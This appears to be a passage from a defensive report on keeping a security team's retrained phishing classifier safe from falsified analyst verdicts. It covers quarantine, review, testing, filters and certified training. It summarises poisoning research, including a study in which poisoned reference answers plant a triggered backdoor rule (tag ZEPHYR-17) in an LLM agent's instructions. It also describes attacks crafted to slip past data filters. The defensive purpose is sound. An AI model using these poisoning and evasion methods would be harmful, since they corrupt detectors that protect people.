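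Phishing classifiers may last longer. Fernando and Komninos (2026) write in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* that phishing models slowly become obsolete. But the phishing web page detector in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) lost only about 10% of its performance on pages nearly five years newer than its training data. The performance of *PhishingHook* (2025), which looks for fraudulent programs on the Ethereum blockchain, declined only slightly over nine months.

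Some features go stale much faster than the model as a whole. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that the networks behind phishing change over time. The researchers worked with the email security company Barracuda on a detector that rates each network by its recent mail, and daily counts worked best. Over almost five months, the detector increased the number of emails flagged as phishing by 3–5% a day. A company could update these counts daily while holding the classifier's verdicts in quarantine, but anyone who can influence the counts would then bypass the quarantine.

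If engineers retrain a classifier in batches, quarantining feedback for two to four weeks will probably lower its detection rate by a few percentage points. Miller and colleagues found that the benefit of retraining more often starts to diminish once the interval is down to around two weeks. A quarantine of several months would be hard to justify for malware.

### Releasing less, and releasing it unevenly

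The company doesn't have to release every verdict to keep its classifier current. On the Windows data, Minnei and colleagues also tried labelling only a tenth of each month's programs. The model caught 85.5% of the malware when they chose the programs with the least certain predictions, almost as much as with every label, and 79.0% when they chose at random. In the twelve-analyst company, a tenth is 960 verdicts, and a second analyst could examine all of them in 192 hours. The labels in the experiment were correct, and an attacker might get events into the sample by crafting them to produce uncertain predictions. But the second analyst would then review those events, which the attacker wants to avoid.

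The company should not fill the gap by retraining the model on its own predictions. Minnei and colleagues tested this on the Windows data, and detection reached 52.3% at best, compared with 56.6% for the model they never retrained. The retrained model repeated its earlier mistakes because they had become part of its training data.

Reviewers' labels can also be more useful than ordinary ones. Without reviewers, Miller and colleagues' classifier caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With 10 reviews a day it caught 77%, and with 80 it caught 89%. When the reviewers recognised only 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of harmless programs as malware, the classifier still caught 82% with 80 reviews a day. The reviewers were simulated, with answers taken from antivirus scans at least eight months after each program appeared. Their errors were random, so the experiment did not test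 an attacker who chooses which programs to mislabel.

That system sent reviewers the programs that looked most malicious among those it would otherwise have labelled benign. A SOC can likewise start by reviewing "benign" verdicts on emails with high scores. The system also gave a reviewer's "benign" label ten times the normal weight in training. If the twelve-analyst company did this, two false labels from a stolen reviewer's account would outweigh the 15 true verdicts on the thief's campaign, so reviewers' labels need a second signature as well.

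"Benign" verdicts should usually wait longer than "malicious" ones. Among programs that VirusTotal scanned more than once, Miller and colleagues found that 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost as many. So late evidence mostly changes "benign" verdicts to "malicious". But if the company releases "malicious" verdicts after one week and "benign" ones after four, the newest three weeks of its retraining set will contain only attacks. The classifier may treat anything new, such as an updated mail program, as a sign of phishing. To prevent this, reviewers could confirm a random sample of recent "benign" verdicts early.

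The wait should also start when each verdict is given. If the company trains every four weeks on whatever it has, a verdict from the first day waits four weeks and one from the last evening hardly waits at all, so a thief would choose the last evening. With a two-week minimum for every verdict, the newest verdict in the running model is between two and six weeks old, instead of between zero and four.

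Banks have a similar problem. Their investigators judge a suspicious payment within a day, but customers may take much longer to report fraud. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a method that uses both the quick feedback and the later, confirmed labels. A SOC could likewise train a second model on fresh verdicts and let it raise alerts but never suppress them. False "benign" verdicts would then not help an attacker until they had passed through quarantine, though false "malicious" ones could still cause unnecessary alerts.

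### Corrections that can't wait

Suppose the classifier starts to block every invoice from a new supplier. The company can't leave the bills unpaid for four weeks, so it needs an exception that works today without changing the model. A safe exception is narrow and temporary:

- It covers only emails with a valid cryptographic signature from the supplier's own domain and no links to other domains.
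- It expires after 14 days, and renewing it requires a new reason and a second person's approval.
- The classifier still scores the emails it covers, and the system records them.

The most important thing about the conditions is how hard they are for an attacker to meet. Anyone can put the supplier's name in the "From" field, but an attacker usually has to break into the supplier's systems to produce a valid signature.

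In practice, exclusions are often broad and permanent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many people maintain. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against a particular technique. An attacker without special privileges could meet 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name just by choosing a filename.

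One of these changes only added a line to exclude a single Windows program from a rule against password theft. Such a line solves an immediate problem for somebody, but nobody has the job of removing it. The study covers a public collection, and a company's private rules may be better or worse. If a company adds four exceptions a week and they last as long as those in Sigma, more than 540 will be in force after three years. If each one expires after 14 days, there will never be more than about eight.

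Exceptions can bypass quarantine in two ways. They can act directly on the security system, as in the ransomware case where intruders allowed their own file to run. Such an exception takes effect at once, and no reviewer of verdicts sees it. Exceptions can also distort the training data. If a suppression rule closes 500 alerts as "benign" and the training job treats them as ordinary verdicts, one person's decision becomes 500 labels. If the rule hides the alerts altogether, the training job may treat their absence as proof that the emails were harmless. The company should therefore record the rule as the source, along with its author, and count all its closures in a family as one judgement. Those verdicts then wait in quarantine like any others, even after the rule has expired.

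### When there is too much to review

Reviewers can easily have more work than they can do properly. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Nearly half correctly identified the activity they were written to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, cites an estimate that an average company can label only 80 items a day by hand. In the twelve-analyst company, 80 reviews a day would take 320 hours a month, a sixth of the team's time.

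Analysts' accuracy can fall over a shift, and a tired reviewer may approve feedback without checking it properly. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites research that attributes burnout to workload, false alarms and too little support from management. It also cites one study in which practitioners objected less to false positives than to managers who cared about metrics while analysts cared about whether the tools were usable. Reviewers will probably release more verdicts if their SOC judges them by the number they release.

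An attacker can add to the reviewers' workload, for instance by sending hundreds of odd but harmless emails that produce disputed verdicts. If unreviewed verdicts leave quarantine automatically after four weeks, the attacker only has to keep the reviewers busy for that long. Keeping those verdicts in quarantine lets him delay the classifier's updates instead, but this is usually less harmful, since a well-chosen tenth of the verdicts may be enough to keep the classifier nearly up to date. Reviewers should work through that tenth first and leave the rest in quarantine.

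The company can also check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Carley and Price (2021), in *Analyzing a human-in-the-loop's decisions for the detection of data poisoning*, propose recording how long a person takes over each answer and how consistent the answers are. They worked with pictures of flowers, but timing would also reveal a reviewer who releases 75 phishing verdicts in ten seconds. A slow reviewer can still be wrong, so the company could also plant some verdicts that it knows are false. A reviewer who catches 17 out of 20 probably recognises most false verdicts of that kind. Each planted verdict needs a mark in its record that reviewers can't see, so that the training job rejects it if a reviewer releases it.

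## What should a retrained classifier have to pass before it is deployed?

Reviewers will sometimes release false verdicts, so the company also has to test the model trained on them. It can measure how each piece of feedback changes a model's accuracy and test the retrained model on examples the attacker could not influence.

### Testing one message at a time

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the spam filter SpamBayes, also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. To test a message, a program takes four steps:

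1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the filter's existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the message under test.
3. Count how many of the 50 validation messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with four more draws and average the differences. If the message clearly causes extra errors, leave it out of training.

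The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 messages from seven versions of the dictionary attack, which fills spam with words from legitimate mail. Training on any of the attack messages reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while training on an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers catches every attack message without flagging any of the ordinary spam.

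The gap between attack messages and ordinary spam is less reassuring than it looks. Only about 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, and training on one ordinary spam message could stop the filter from recognizing up to 18% of them as legitimate. A filter trained on 20 messages is very sensitive to one more, which makes an attack easier to see but also makes ordinary messages look harmful. Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as small and preliminary, and a company would have to choose its threshold before seeing where the gap lies.

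RONI failed completely against focused attacks, in which the spam contains the words of one particular future email, such as a rival's bid. The validation messages come from past mail and rarely contain those words, so training on an attack message causes hardly any extra errors on them.

False verdicts on a phishing campaign are hard to catch for the same reason. The thief's campaign makes up 75 of the twelve-analyst company's 9,600 events, so a random sample of 50 has only a 32% chance of including any of it. Even if the sample does include some, four out of five labels on the campaign are false, so a new false verdict would seem to make the model more accurate. RONI therefore needs validation labels that are known to be right. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on only that data, but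 it leaves open whether a small trusted set is enough.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a version of RONI that starts from a known mistake and looks for training examples that push the model towards it. This helps once an attack has been discovered. But both this version and the original may miss examples that do little harm individually but a lot together.

### Testing whole batches

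The thief's verdicts are examples of this kind. If the campaign has its own leaf in a decision tree, removing one of the 60 false verdicts raises the campaign's score only from 20% (15/75) to 20.3% (15/74), while removing all 60 raises it to 100%.

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extended RONI to batches. Its method groups the training data by a recorded property, such as the account or device it came from. It trains a model with and without each group, tests both on trusted data, and removes the group if the model does better without it. In the paper's tests, this worked better than an improved version of RONI.

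Testing verdicts grouped by family or account also takes much less computation than testing them individually. If training takes one minute, testing 9,600 verdicts individually takes 160 hours. Testing 400 families takes under seven hours, and testing 12 accounts takes 12 minutes.

However, Baracaldo and colleagues assumed in their experiments that compromised devices send only poisoned data and honest devices send none. The stolen account gave 740 true verdicts and 60 false ones, so removing all 800 might make the model worse overall. The company should instead test each account's verdicts on each family separately, at least for the families that earlier checks flagged. The reviewer's screen already shows how much those verdicts change the model's scores, and testing the model on trusted examples would show whether the change is an improvement.

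The removal rule also needs a margin. Baracaldo and colleagues' version removes a group if leaving it out improves accuracy at all. With hundreds of groups, that rule would remove many honest ones by chance.

Another version of the method, for companies without trusted data, uses half of each source's data for training and half for evaluation. A source could then influence its own evaluation. In a simulation, the correct boundary between two classes was at 0, and false labels from one source had moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing that source from the training half brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation half still contained the source's false labels, and the better model's predictions matched fewer of them. Removing the source from both halves raised accuracy to 93%.

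An account's labels should therefore never be used to test that account's own verdicts. This rule doesn't help if the attacker controls several accounts whose false labels support one another.

### The protected test set

A protected test set avoids this problem because no source of feedback can add to it directly. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of selected attacks and normal content that every new classifier must classify accurately before launch. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) models a malware detector that keeps taking in new files, where the defender similarly holds back a set of files that the attacker doesn't know and that aren't used in training.

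For the twelve-analyst company, a reasonable set of rules would be:

- Each label rests on a strong outcome, such as a forensic report, or on a thorough examination by two people who gave no verdict on that family.
- The set is on a system with separate logins, and the training job can't read it.
- Adding, changing or deleting an example requires two signatures and leaves a record.
- Engineers see the results for each family but not the messages. Otherwise they might adjust a failing model until it passes this particular test.
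- Every month the company adds examples from random audits and reopened cases, because a test made only of old phishing says little about the current kind.

The protected set should include messages from families in the training data, but not the training messages themselves. The candidate will misclassify any verified emails from the thief's campaign, but if the company has verified none, the candidate can pass the whole test and still miss every email in the campaign. The quality of the set therefore depends on the audits and investigations that supply it.

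### Why one overall score is not enough

Suppose the protected set has 10,000 messages, including 10 from the thief's campaign. A model that misses all 10 loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, and small improvements elsewhere can easily hide the loss:

| Test messages | Number | Current model correct | Candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail | 5,000 | 4,900 | 4,925 |
| Other phishing | 4,990 | 4,840 | 4,850 |
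| The thief's campaign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 97.50% | 97.75% |

A rule that accepts any candidate with a higher overall score would accept this one. Separate scores for phishing and legitimate mail wouldn't reveal the problem, which shows only in the family's own result, because the candidate and the current model both catch 4,850 of the 5,000 phishing messages.

Attackers can poison training data to make a detector miss specific malware. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a poisoned detector missed over 80% of the chosen malware, while its detection of other malware hardly changed. The poison made up 15% of the training data, which is a large share.

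Results by family are noisier, though. If a model catches 90% of a family in the long run, it has a 1.3% chance of catching six or fewer of ten test messages. Across 400 such families, about five would score that low by chance. A moderate drop should therefore prompt a reviewer to test more messages from that family. A drop from ten to zero is almost never luck and should block the candidate. Near-copies make these figures less reliable because a model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the ten messages should differ as much as the family allows.

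Results by family will still miss a backdoor unless the company happens to have verified a message with the trigger.

### When the attacker reaches the test answers

*When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can corrupt training answers and sometimes test answers. The attacker targets SkillOpt, a program that improves an AI agent by editing a Skill, the written instructions the agent reads before every task. SkillOpt doesn't change the language model itself.

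SkillOpt has an agent attempt a batch of training tasks and compares its answers with reference answers. A language model called the Analyst reads the failures and proposes edits to the agent's instructions. SkillOpt merges and ranks the edits, applies the best few to create a candidate set of instructions, and tests it on separate validation tasks. The candidate replaces the current instructions only if it scores higher. The reference answers for the training tasks therefore influence which edits the Analyst proposes, and those for the validation tasks determine which edits are kept.

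In the main experiment the agent answered short factual questions. The attacker put a tag, ZEPHYR-17, in front of some questions and changed their reference answers to "ZEPHYR VERIFIED". The attacker wanted the instructions to include a rule to give that answer whenever the tag appeared.

| Poisoned training answers | Poisoned validation answers | Runs | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
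| 10 of 100 | None | 1 | The Analyst wrote it, but no candidate with it passed |
| 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1 | It passed and stayed |
| 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1 | It passed and stayed |
| 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1 | It passed and stayed |
| 120 of 400 | None | 3 | It passed and stayed in all three |

The third row shows how poisoned test answers can help a worse candidate win. The candidate with the rule scored 77 out of 100, against 70 for the current instructions. It matched all 10 poisoned answers and got 67 of the 90 clean questions right. If the current instructions missed all 10 poisoned questions, they got 70 clean ones right, and the candidate won despite doing slightly worse on the clean questions.

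Clean validation is not a reliable barrier either. In another single run with 100 training questions, five poisoned answers got the rule through clean validation, although ten had failed. Koh and colleagues attribute such reversals to chance in how the Analyst writes edits, which edits are grouped together, and how good the current instructions already are, so their results don't establish a safe number of poisoned answers.

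With 120 of 400 training answers poisoned, the final instructions from each of the three runs produced the attacker's answer on all 200 new questions with the tag and on none of 200 without it. In the one run where ordinary accuracy could be compared with that of instructions trained without poison, it was 169 against 171 out of 200, so a test without the tag could hardly have detected the rule. Deleting the rule from the instructions stopped the attacker's answers and left ordinary accuracy unchanged.

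A harmful rule can pass because of the edits that accompany it, which Koh and colleagues call the carrier effect. They measured it on 40 clean questions that the agent answered inconsistently, with a pass mark of 0.175:

| Instructions | Average score | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.170 | 3 of 10 tests |
| With the attacker's rule | 0.170 | 3 of 10 |
| With a useful edit | 0.3725 | 10 of 10 |
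| With both | 0.3775 | 10 of 10 |

The attacker's rule doesn't affect performance on clean questions. SkillOpt accepts or rejects all of a candidate's edits together, so it accepts the rule along with the useful edit. A retrained classifier has the same weakness, because the twelve-analyst company's 9,540 true verdicts probably improve the candidate enough to hide the damage from the 60 false ones.

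Koh and colleagues suggest testing each candidate with one edit left out at a time, but they haven't tried it. In their own figures, leaving out the attacker's rule changes the score by only 0.005, so the test would show that the rule was useless on clean questions but not that it was dangerous. A company could reject every edit that doesn't improve the score, but would then also lose rules for rare situations that the test doesn't cover.

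The attack failed on spreadsheet tasks, where the attacker wanted the agent to write a phrase into a particular cell as well as complete the requested work. The attacker poisoned 20 of 80 training tasks and, in a stronger version, also 10 of 40 validation tasks. None of the three runs of either version kept the exact rule. The Analyst saw the tag, the phrase and the cell, but its instructions were to write general advice and leave out details such as cell addresses.

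When the researchers relaxed that instruction, the Analyst proposed the exact rule. In two of the three runs, SkillOpt's limit on the number of edits then removed the rule before it could enter a candidate. The third run often had few enough edits to keep them all, and the rule survived. The agent followed it on 32 of 40 new tasks with the tag. Neither the instruction nor the edit limit was designed as a defence, and both could also block useful rules.

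All these experiments used one optimiser and one language model. A classifier with numerical weights might take more or less poison to corrupt, but false labels in its test set could likewise lead the company to choose the wrong model. The company should therefore protect its test labels more strictly than its training labels.

### Running the candidate beside the current model

A test set contains only mail that somebody has verified, so it can't show how the candidate handles the rest of the mail the company receives. Bursztein recommends a "dark launch", in which the candidate scores the same traffic as the current model but its decisions have no effect. Engineers can then study the cases where the two disagree.

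If the company receives 100,000 emails a week and the models disagree on 400, a program can group those 400 by family and by which model flagged them. Some disagreement is welcome, since retraining is meant to change the model. The most worrying group is email that the current model flags and the candidate passes. The thief's campaign produced 75 alerts in four weeks, or about 19 a week. If it continues at that rate, about 19 similar emails that the candidate would let through will appear during a week of silent running. A reviewer can examine a few of them without knowing anything about the stolen account.

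The thief can avoid this by sending nothing until the company has deployed the new model. Backtesting, which runs both models on stored mail, is harder to avoid because he has already sent the 75 emails. The current model flags all of them, and the candidate lets them all through. This comparison doesn't use the analysts' labels, so the false verdicts can't distort it. But if the thief has planted a backdoor and never sent an email with the trigger, neither comparison will reveal it.

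After silent running, the company can deploy the candidate gradually, for example to 5% of mailboxes in the first week, 25% in the second and all of them in the third. If it chooses the mailboxes at random, it can compare the candidate fairly with the current model (an A/B test). It might still leave the accounts department until last, since a mistake there could be expensive.

Gradual rollout is better at revealing blocked legitimate mail than missed phishing. People soon complain about missing invoices, but only about one of the campaign's 19 weekly emails would reach the first 5% of mailboxes. If investigators trace 5% of malicious emails to an incident, they have about a 5% chance of discovering the problem from that email. The slow start limits the damage to about one delivered email in the first week, but the lack of incidents is no reason to trust the model. The old model should keep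 scoring all mail during the rollout so that engineers can see disagreements and roll back quickly if they find a serious one.

### Slow poisoning

All these comparisons depend on which model the company uses as the reference. If each candidate only has to be about as good as its predecessor, an attacker can weaken the classifier a little at each retraining without any candidate failing the comparison.

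Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, showed this with detectors for industrial plants. Such a detector learns to predict normal sensor readings and raises an alert when the readings stay too far from its predictions. Engineers retrain it regularly because plants change. In this study, the retraining data included only readings that had raised no alert, which excludes sudden changes but admits gradual ones.

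The attacker controls a sensor and wants to report a false water level without triggering an alert. In the simpler of two methods, he starts with normal readings and tries readings halfway between these and the false ones. If the detector would raise an alert, he tries a smaller step. Otherwise, he lets the detector train on the new readings and starts again from there. He stops when the detector accepts the false water level as normal.

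The researchers simulated seven attacks on recorded data from a small water treatment plant. When the detector processed two readings at a time, this method succeeded for all seven attacks, using 1 to 11 poisoned sequences. When the detector processed 30 at a time, the method succeeded for six, using 5 to 39. The attacker also had to avoid causing false alarms on normal data, so a check for new false alarms would not have stopped the attacker.

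Kravchik and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, but many attacks still needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained. A real plant might change before such an attack finished, or an operator might notice it. A stricter alert threshold made the attack harder, as did using two detectors with different window lengths, either of which could raise an alert. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against one detector and 5 against the other, but 62 against both together.

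Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *BEBP*, tested a similar attack on classifiers of network traffic. In each round the attacker added events that the current model considered normal but that were close to its boundary with attacks. Retraining moved the boundary towards the real attacks, and he then added events near the new boundary. For one simple model, logistic regression, on a public dataset from 1999, the accuracy was:

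| Round | Accuracy | Average change per round since the previous row | Change since round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | – | – |
| 5 | 93.1% | −1.0 points | −4.8 points |
| 10 | 87.5% | −1.1 points | −10.5 points |
| 15 | 81.2% | −1.3 points | −16.8 points |

A rule that allowed each model to fall two points below its predecessor would probably have accepted all 15 retrainings. The same limit measured against the round 0 model would have stopped the attack by round 5.

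The choice of test data also mattered. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on events from the same collection as the training data and on a separate official test set. On a second dataset, the logistic regression model's accuracy after five rounds had risen from 85.4% to 88.2% on events from the training collection but fallen from 77.3% to 70.5% on the official test set. An engineer who saw only the first result would have thought the model was improving. The other five models got worse on both.

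Some systems keep a sample of old events, called a replay buffer, and train on it at every update so the model doesn't forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that one corrupted entry in such a buffer affects every later update.

In the twelve-analyst company, versions 2 and 3 of the classifier both trained on the false verdicts from the stolen account, so version 3 looks no worse than version 2. Only version 1 still flags the campaign. The company should therefore compare each candidate with a fixed old model as well as with its predecessor, both on the protected test set and in silent running.

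The two comparisons need separate limits. If a family's detection rate is allowed to fall by up to five percentage points at each retraining, it could fall by 65 points over 13 retrainings in a year without breaking the rule. A second rule, that no family may fall more than ten points below the fixed model's result, would stop the decline at the third retraining.

A fixed model goes out of date, so a retrained classifier proves little by beating it on new phishing. The fixed model is most useful as a baseline for the phishing families it already handled well. For a family that appeared later, the company can use the result of the first approved model that learned to recognise it, once someone has independently checked a sample of the family. Sometimes a drop in detection is legitimate, for example when a supplier starts using a mail service that only phishers used before. A reviewer can then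 approve a lower minimum for that family, with a written reason. The minimum should never change automatically with each new model, because the attacker could then change it too.

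## Can the training method limit the harm from feedback that passes every check?

Some false verdicts will probably get past the checks, the reviewers and the tests on the finished model. The training method can limit the damage they do, but no method can cope with an unlimited number of them. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how many are too many when the attacker is as capable as possible. For a classifier to reach an error rate of ε, the share η of the training examples that he controls has to stay below

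ε / (1 + ε).

For an error rate of 1% the limit is 0.99%, or 95 of the twelve-analyst company's 9,600 verdicts.

A simplified argument shows where the limit comes from. Suppose one kind of email makes up a share ε of the company's mail, and nothing in the rest of the mail reveals whether that kind is malicious. Honest examples of it make up (1 − η) · ε of the training set. The attacker uses all his examples to give the same kind of email the opposite label. The two labels are equally common when

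(1 − η) · ε = η,

which gives η = ε / (1 + ε). The training set then looks the same whichever label is true, so any training method can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of ε. In the company's case, 95 false verdicts would face 95 true ones.

A larger training set doesn't raise the limit, and getting close to it takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the attacker's share is Δ below the limit, the number of examples must be at least on the order of

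ε/Δ² + *d*/Δ,

where *d* measures how flexible the classifier is. Halving Δ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

Kearns and Li assume an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of events and the current state of the training algorithm. They also require the algorithm to work for every possible distribution. Real attackers know less and real mail is easier to learn from than the worst case, so a company may do better than the formula suggests. Honest mistakes also do less harm than deliberate ones if they are random. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that many efficient algorithms can be modified to learn accurately when each label is wrong with any fixed probability below one half.

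In other ways, results can be worse in practice. The formula is a limit for any algorithm, however slow, and a fast one may tolerate less false feedback. A model with a 1% error rate could still miss the thief's whole campaign. The thief also chooses which verdicts to falsify, whereas Kearns and Li's attacker replaces a random share of the examples. Blanc and colleagues found that this choice gives the attacker essentially no advantage against algorithms that work for every distribution. If the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the advantage can be arbitrarily large, though they proved this with artificial problems and a standard cryptographic assumption.

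The advantage shrinks to about a factor of two for algorithms in which contradictory labels on the same event cancel out. But cancelling them discards the information that at least one label is false. In one of the artificial problems, the most robust algorithm depends on that information, which is another reason to keep conflicting verdicts in the store.

Kearns and Li showed that, for some simple kinds of rule, learning from examples with both labels tolerates more malicious errors than learning from examples with only one. A company that trains only on "malicious" verdicts because it distrusts "benign" ones could therefore lose some of that tolerance.

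### Filtering the retraining set

A statistical filter removes suspicious examples just before training. Many filters look for outliers, on the theory that an example has to be unusual to change a model much. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, found that such a filter worked well against attacks that optimised the poisoned events only for damage. Flipped labels were much harder to detect, and they did more damage than the optimised events when the data was filtered, though less when it was not.

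Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, designed a filter for security classifiers. It targets backdoors that an attacker plants with correctly labelled benign events, including the 2020 attack on malware classifiers. The filter works in six steps:

1. Select the features that best separate malicious from benign events. For network traffic this meant 4 of about 1,100 features, and for malware 16 of about 2,300.
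2. Group the "benign" events into clusters with similar values of those features.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the "malicious" events, on the assumption that both are clean.
4. Measure the model's loss on every other cluster. A high loss means that the model disagrees with the "benign" labels there.
5. Add the clusters with the lowest loss, 5% of the total at a time, and retrain after each addition until the training set includes 80% of the clusters.
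6. Discard the remaining clusters, or "patch" them by replacing their most important features with values from the accepted events.

The table shows how often malicious events with the trigger got past the classifier:

| Data | Poisoned share | No defence | Discarding | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 9.75% |
| Network traffic | 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 10.95% |
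| Malware | 1% | 34.27% | 7.04% | 25.13% |
| Malware | 2% | 59.42% | 20.98% | 68.18% |
| Malware | 4% | 98.67% | 6.22% | – |

Severi and colleagues reported a best reduction of 90%, with poisoning rates of up to 5%. Discarding clusters was clearly safer than patching them. In one of these cases, patching left the attack more successful than it was with no defence. But patching preserved more of the classifier's usefulness. On the malware data, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.6% of harmless files after patching and about 2.1% after discarding.

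The thief's 60 false "benign" verdicts would probably form a small cluster that looks like phishing, so this filter might well discard them, although the experiments included no false labels. The filter would not catch false "malicious" verdicts, because it treats every "malicious" verdict as correct. It could also discard honest verdicts on an unusual new supplier. A company could avoid that loss by sending suspicious clusters to a reviewer instead of deleting them.

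### Attacks that pass the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested attacks designed to evade filters. They used five common filters, each set to remove the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class centres. The other three flagged examples that a model fitted badly, that departed from the main patterns in the data, or that had no close neighbours.

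These filters stopped every older attack the paper tested, but not the new attacks it introduced. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The attacker placed the poisoned examples in a few tight groups, so that each had close neighbours and looked normal to a filter for isolated points. He also treated the filters as constraints and searched for the most harmful examples that satisfied them. In the fastest version, he first chose the bad model the defender should end up with, then calculated which examples would produce it. This version reached a 17% error rate on the spam data in 27 seconds, while a slower method took 286 minutes.

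The experiments by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The main experiments used linear classifiers, which are simpler than the tree models common in security. Earlier work had also shown that, on two image datasets, no attack of this size could do much damage if the defender used both filters based on class centres.

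A filter's success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. An attacker can run a published filter on his own examples and change them until they pass. Severi and colleagues concede that this could happen to their filter. An attacker could build his trigger partly from unimportant features so that the poisoned events no longer cluster together, though this would probably make the backdoor less effective.

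Other parts of the pipeline make such attacks harder. An outlier filter may miss tight groups of poisoned examples, but a check for duplicates is designed to find them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang considered only automatic filters, and they note that their poisoned examples might still look odd to a human expert.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified methods provide a guarantee, or certificate, for a single prediction. It means the classifier would give this event the same label if an attacker had changed up to *r* of the training examples, even if the attacker knew exactly how the method works. If the training set already contains up to *r* changed examples, the prediction is therefore the same as it would have been without the attack.

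A certified prediction can still be wrong. A program that labels every email benign would miss every attack, yet it would qualify for an unlimited certificate because no training data could change its answer.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by splitting the training data:

1. A hash function assigns each example to one of *k* groups. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any others.
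2. Engineers train a separate model on each group, with fixed random settings so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. The *k* models vote on each new event.

Adding or removing one training example affects one group and therefore at most one vote. A vote that switches from the winning label to the other one reduces the gap by two. If the winning label has *n*₁ votes and the other has *n*₂, the certificate is

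*r* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the losing label and 0 if it would go to the winner. With 50 models and a vote of 40 to 10, for example, the attacker can add or remove at least 14 examples without changing the result.

A false verdict can count as two of these changes, because it removes the true label and adds a false one, possibly in another group. Levine and Feizi therefore designed a second version to defend against attackers who change only labels. It assigns events to groups regardless of their labels, so each false label affects only one vote. Each model learns from all the events without their labels, plus the labels from its own group.

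| Version and data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 additions or removals |
| Original, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 additions or removals |
| Original, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 additions or removals |
| Labels only, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 false labels |
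| Labels only, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 false labels |

The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still certified and correctly classified. A certificate can't exceed *k*/2, so a large one needs many models, which leaves less data for each. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, going from 50 to 250 models lowered the accuracy and the median certificate. The version for false labels did much better because its models could learn what the photographs had in common before they saw any labels. This version assumes the attacker hasn't tampered with the events, so it offers no protection against crafted emails.

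Later work has refined the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models to get larger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that an unproven conjecture is true and the models learn from as little data as possible. The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

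### Certificates from random label flips

Another way to get a certificate is to add random errors to the labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) start from a hypothetical procedure in which engineers make many copies of the training set, flip each label in each copy with probability *q*, train a classifier on every copy and take a vote among the classifiers. If nearly all of them agree despite the random errors, a few deliberate errors can't change the outcome.

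When a share *p* of the classifiers votes for the winning label, the prediction is safe against

*r* = log(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))) / (2(1 − 2*q*) · log((1 − *q*)/*q*)) false labels, rounded down.

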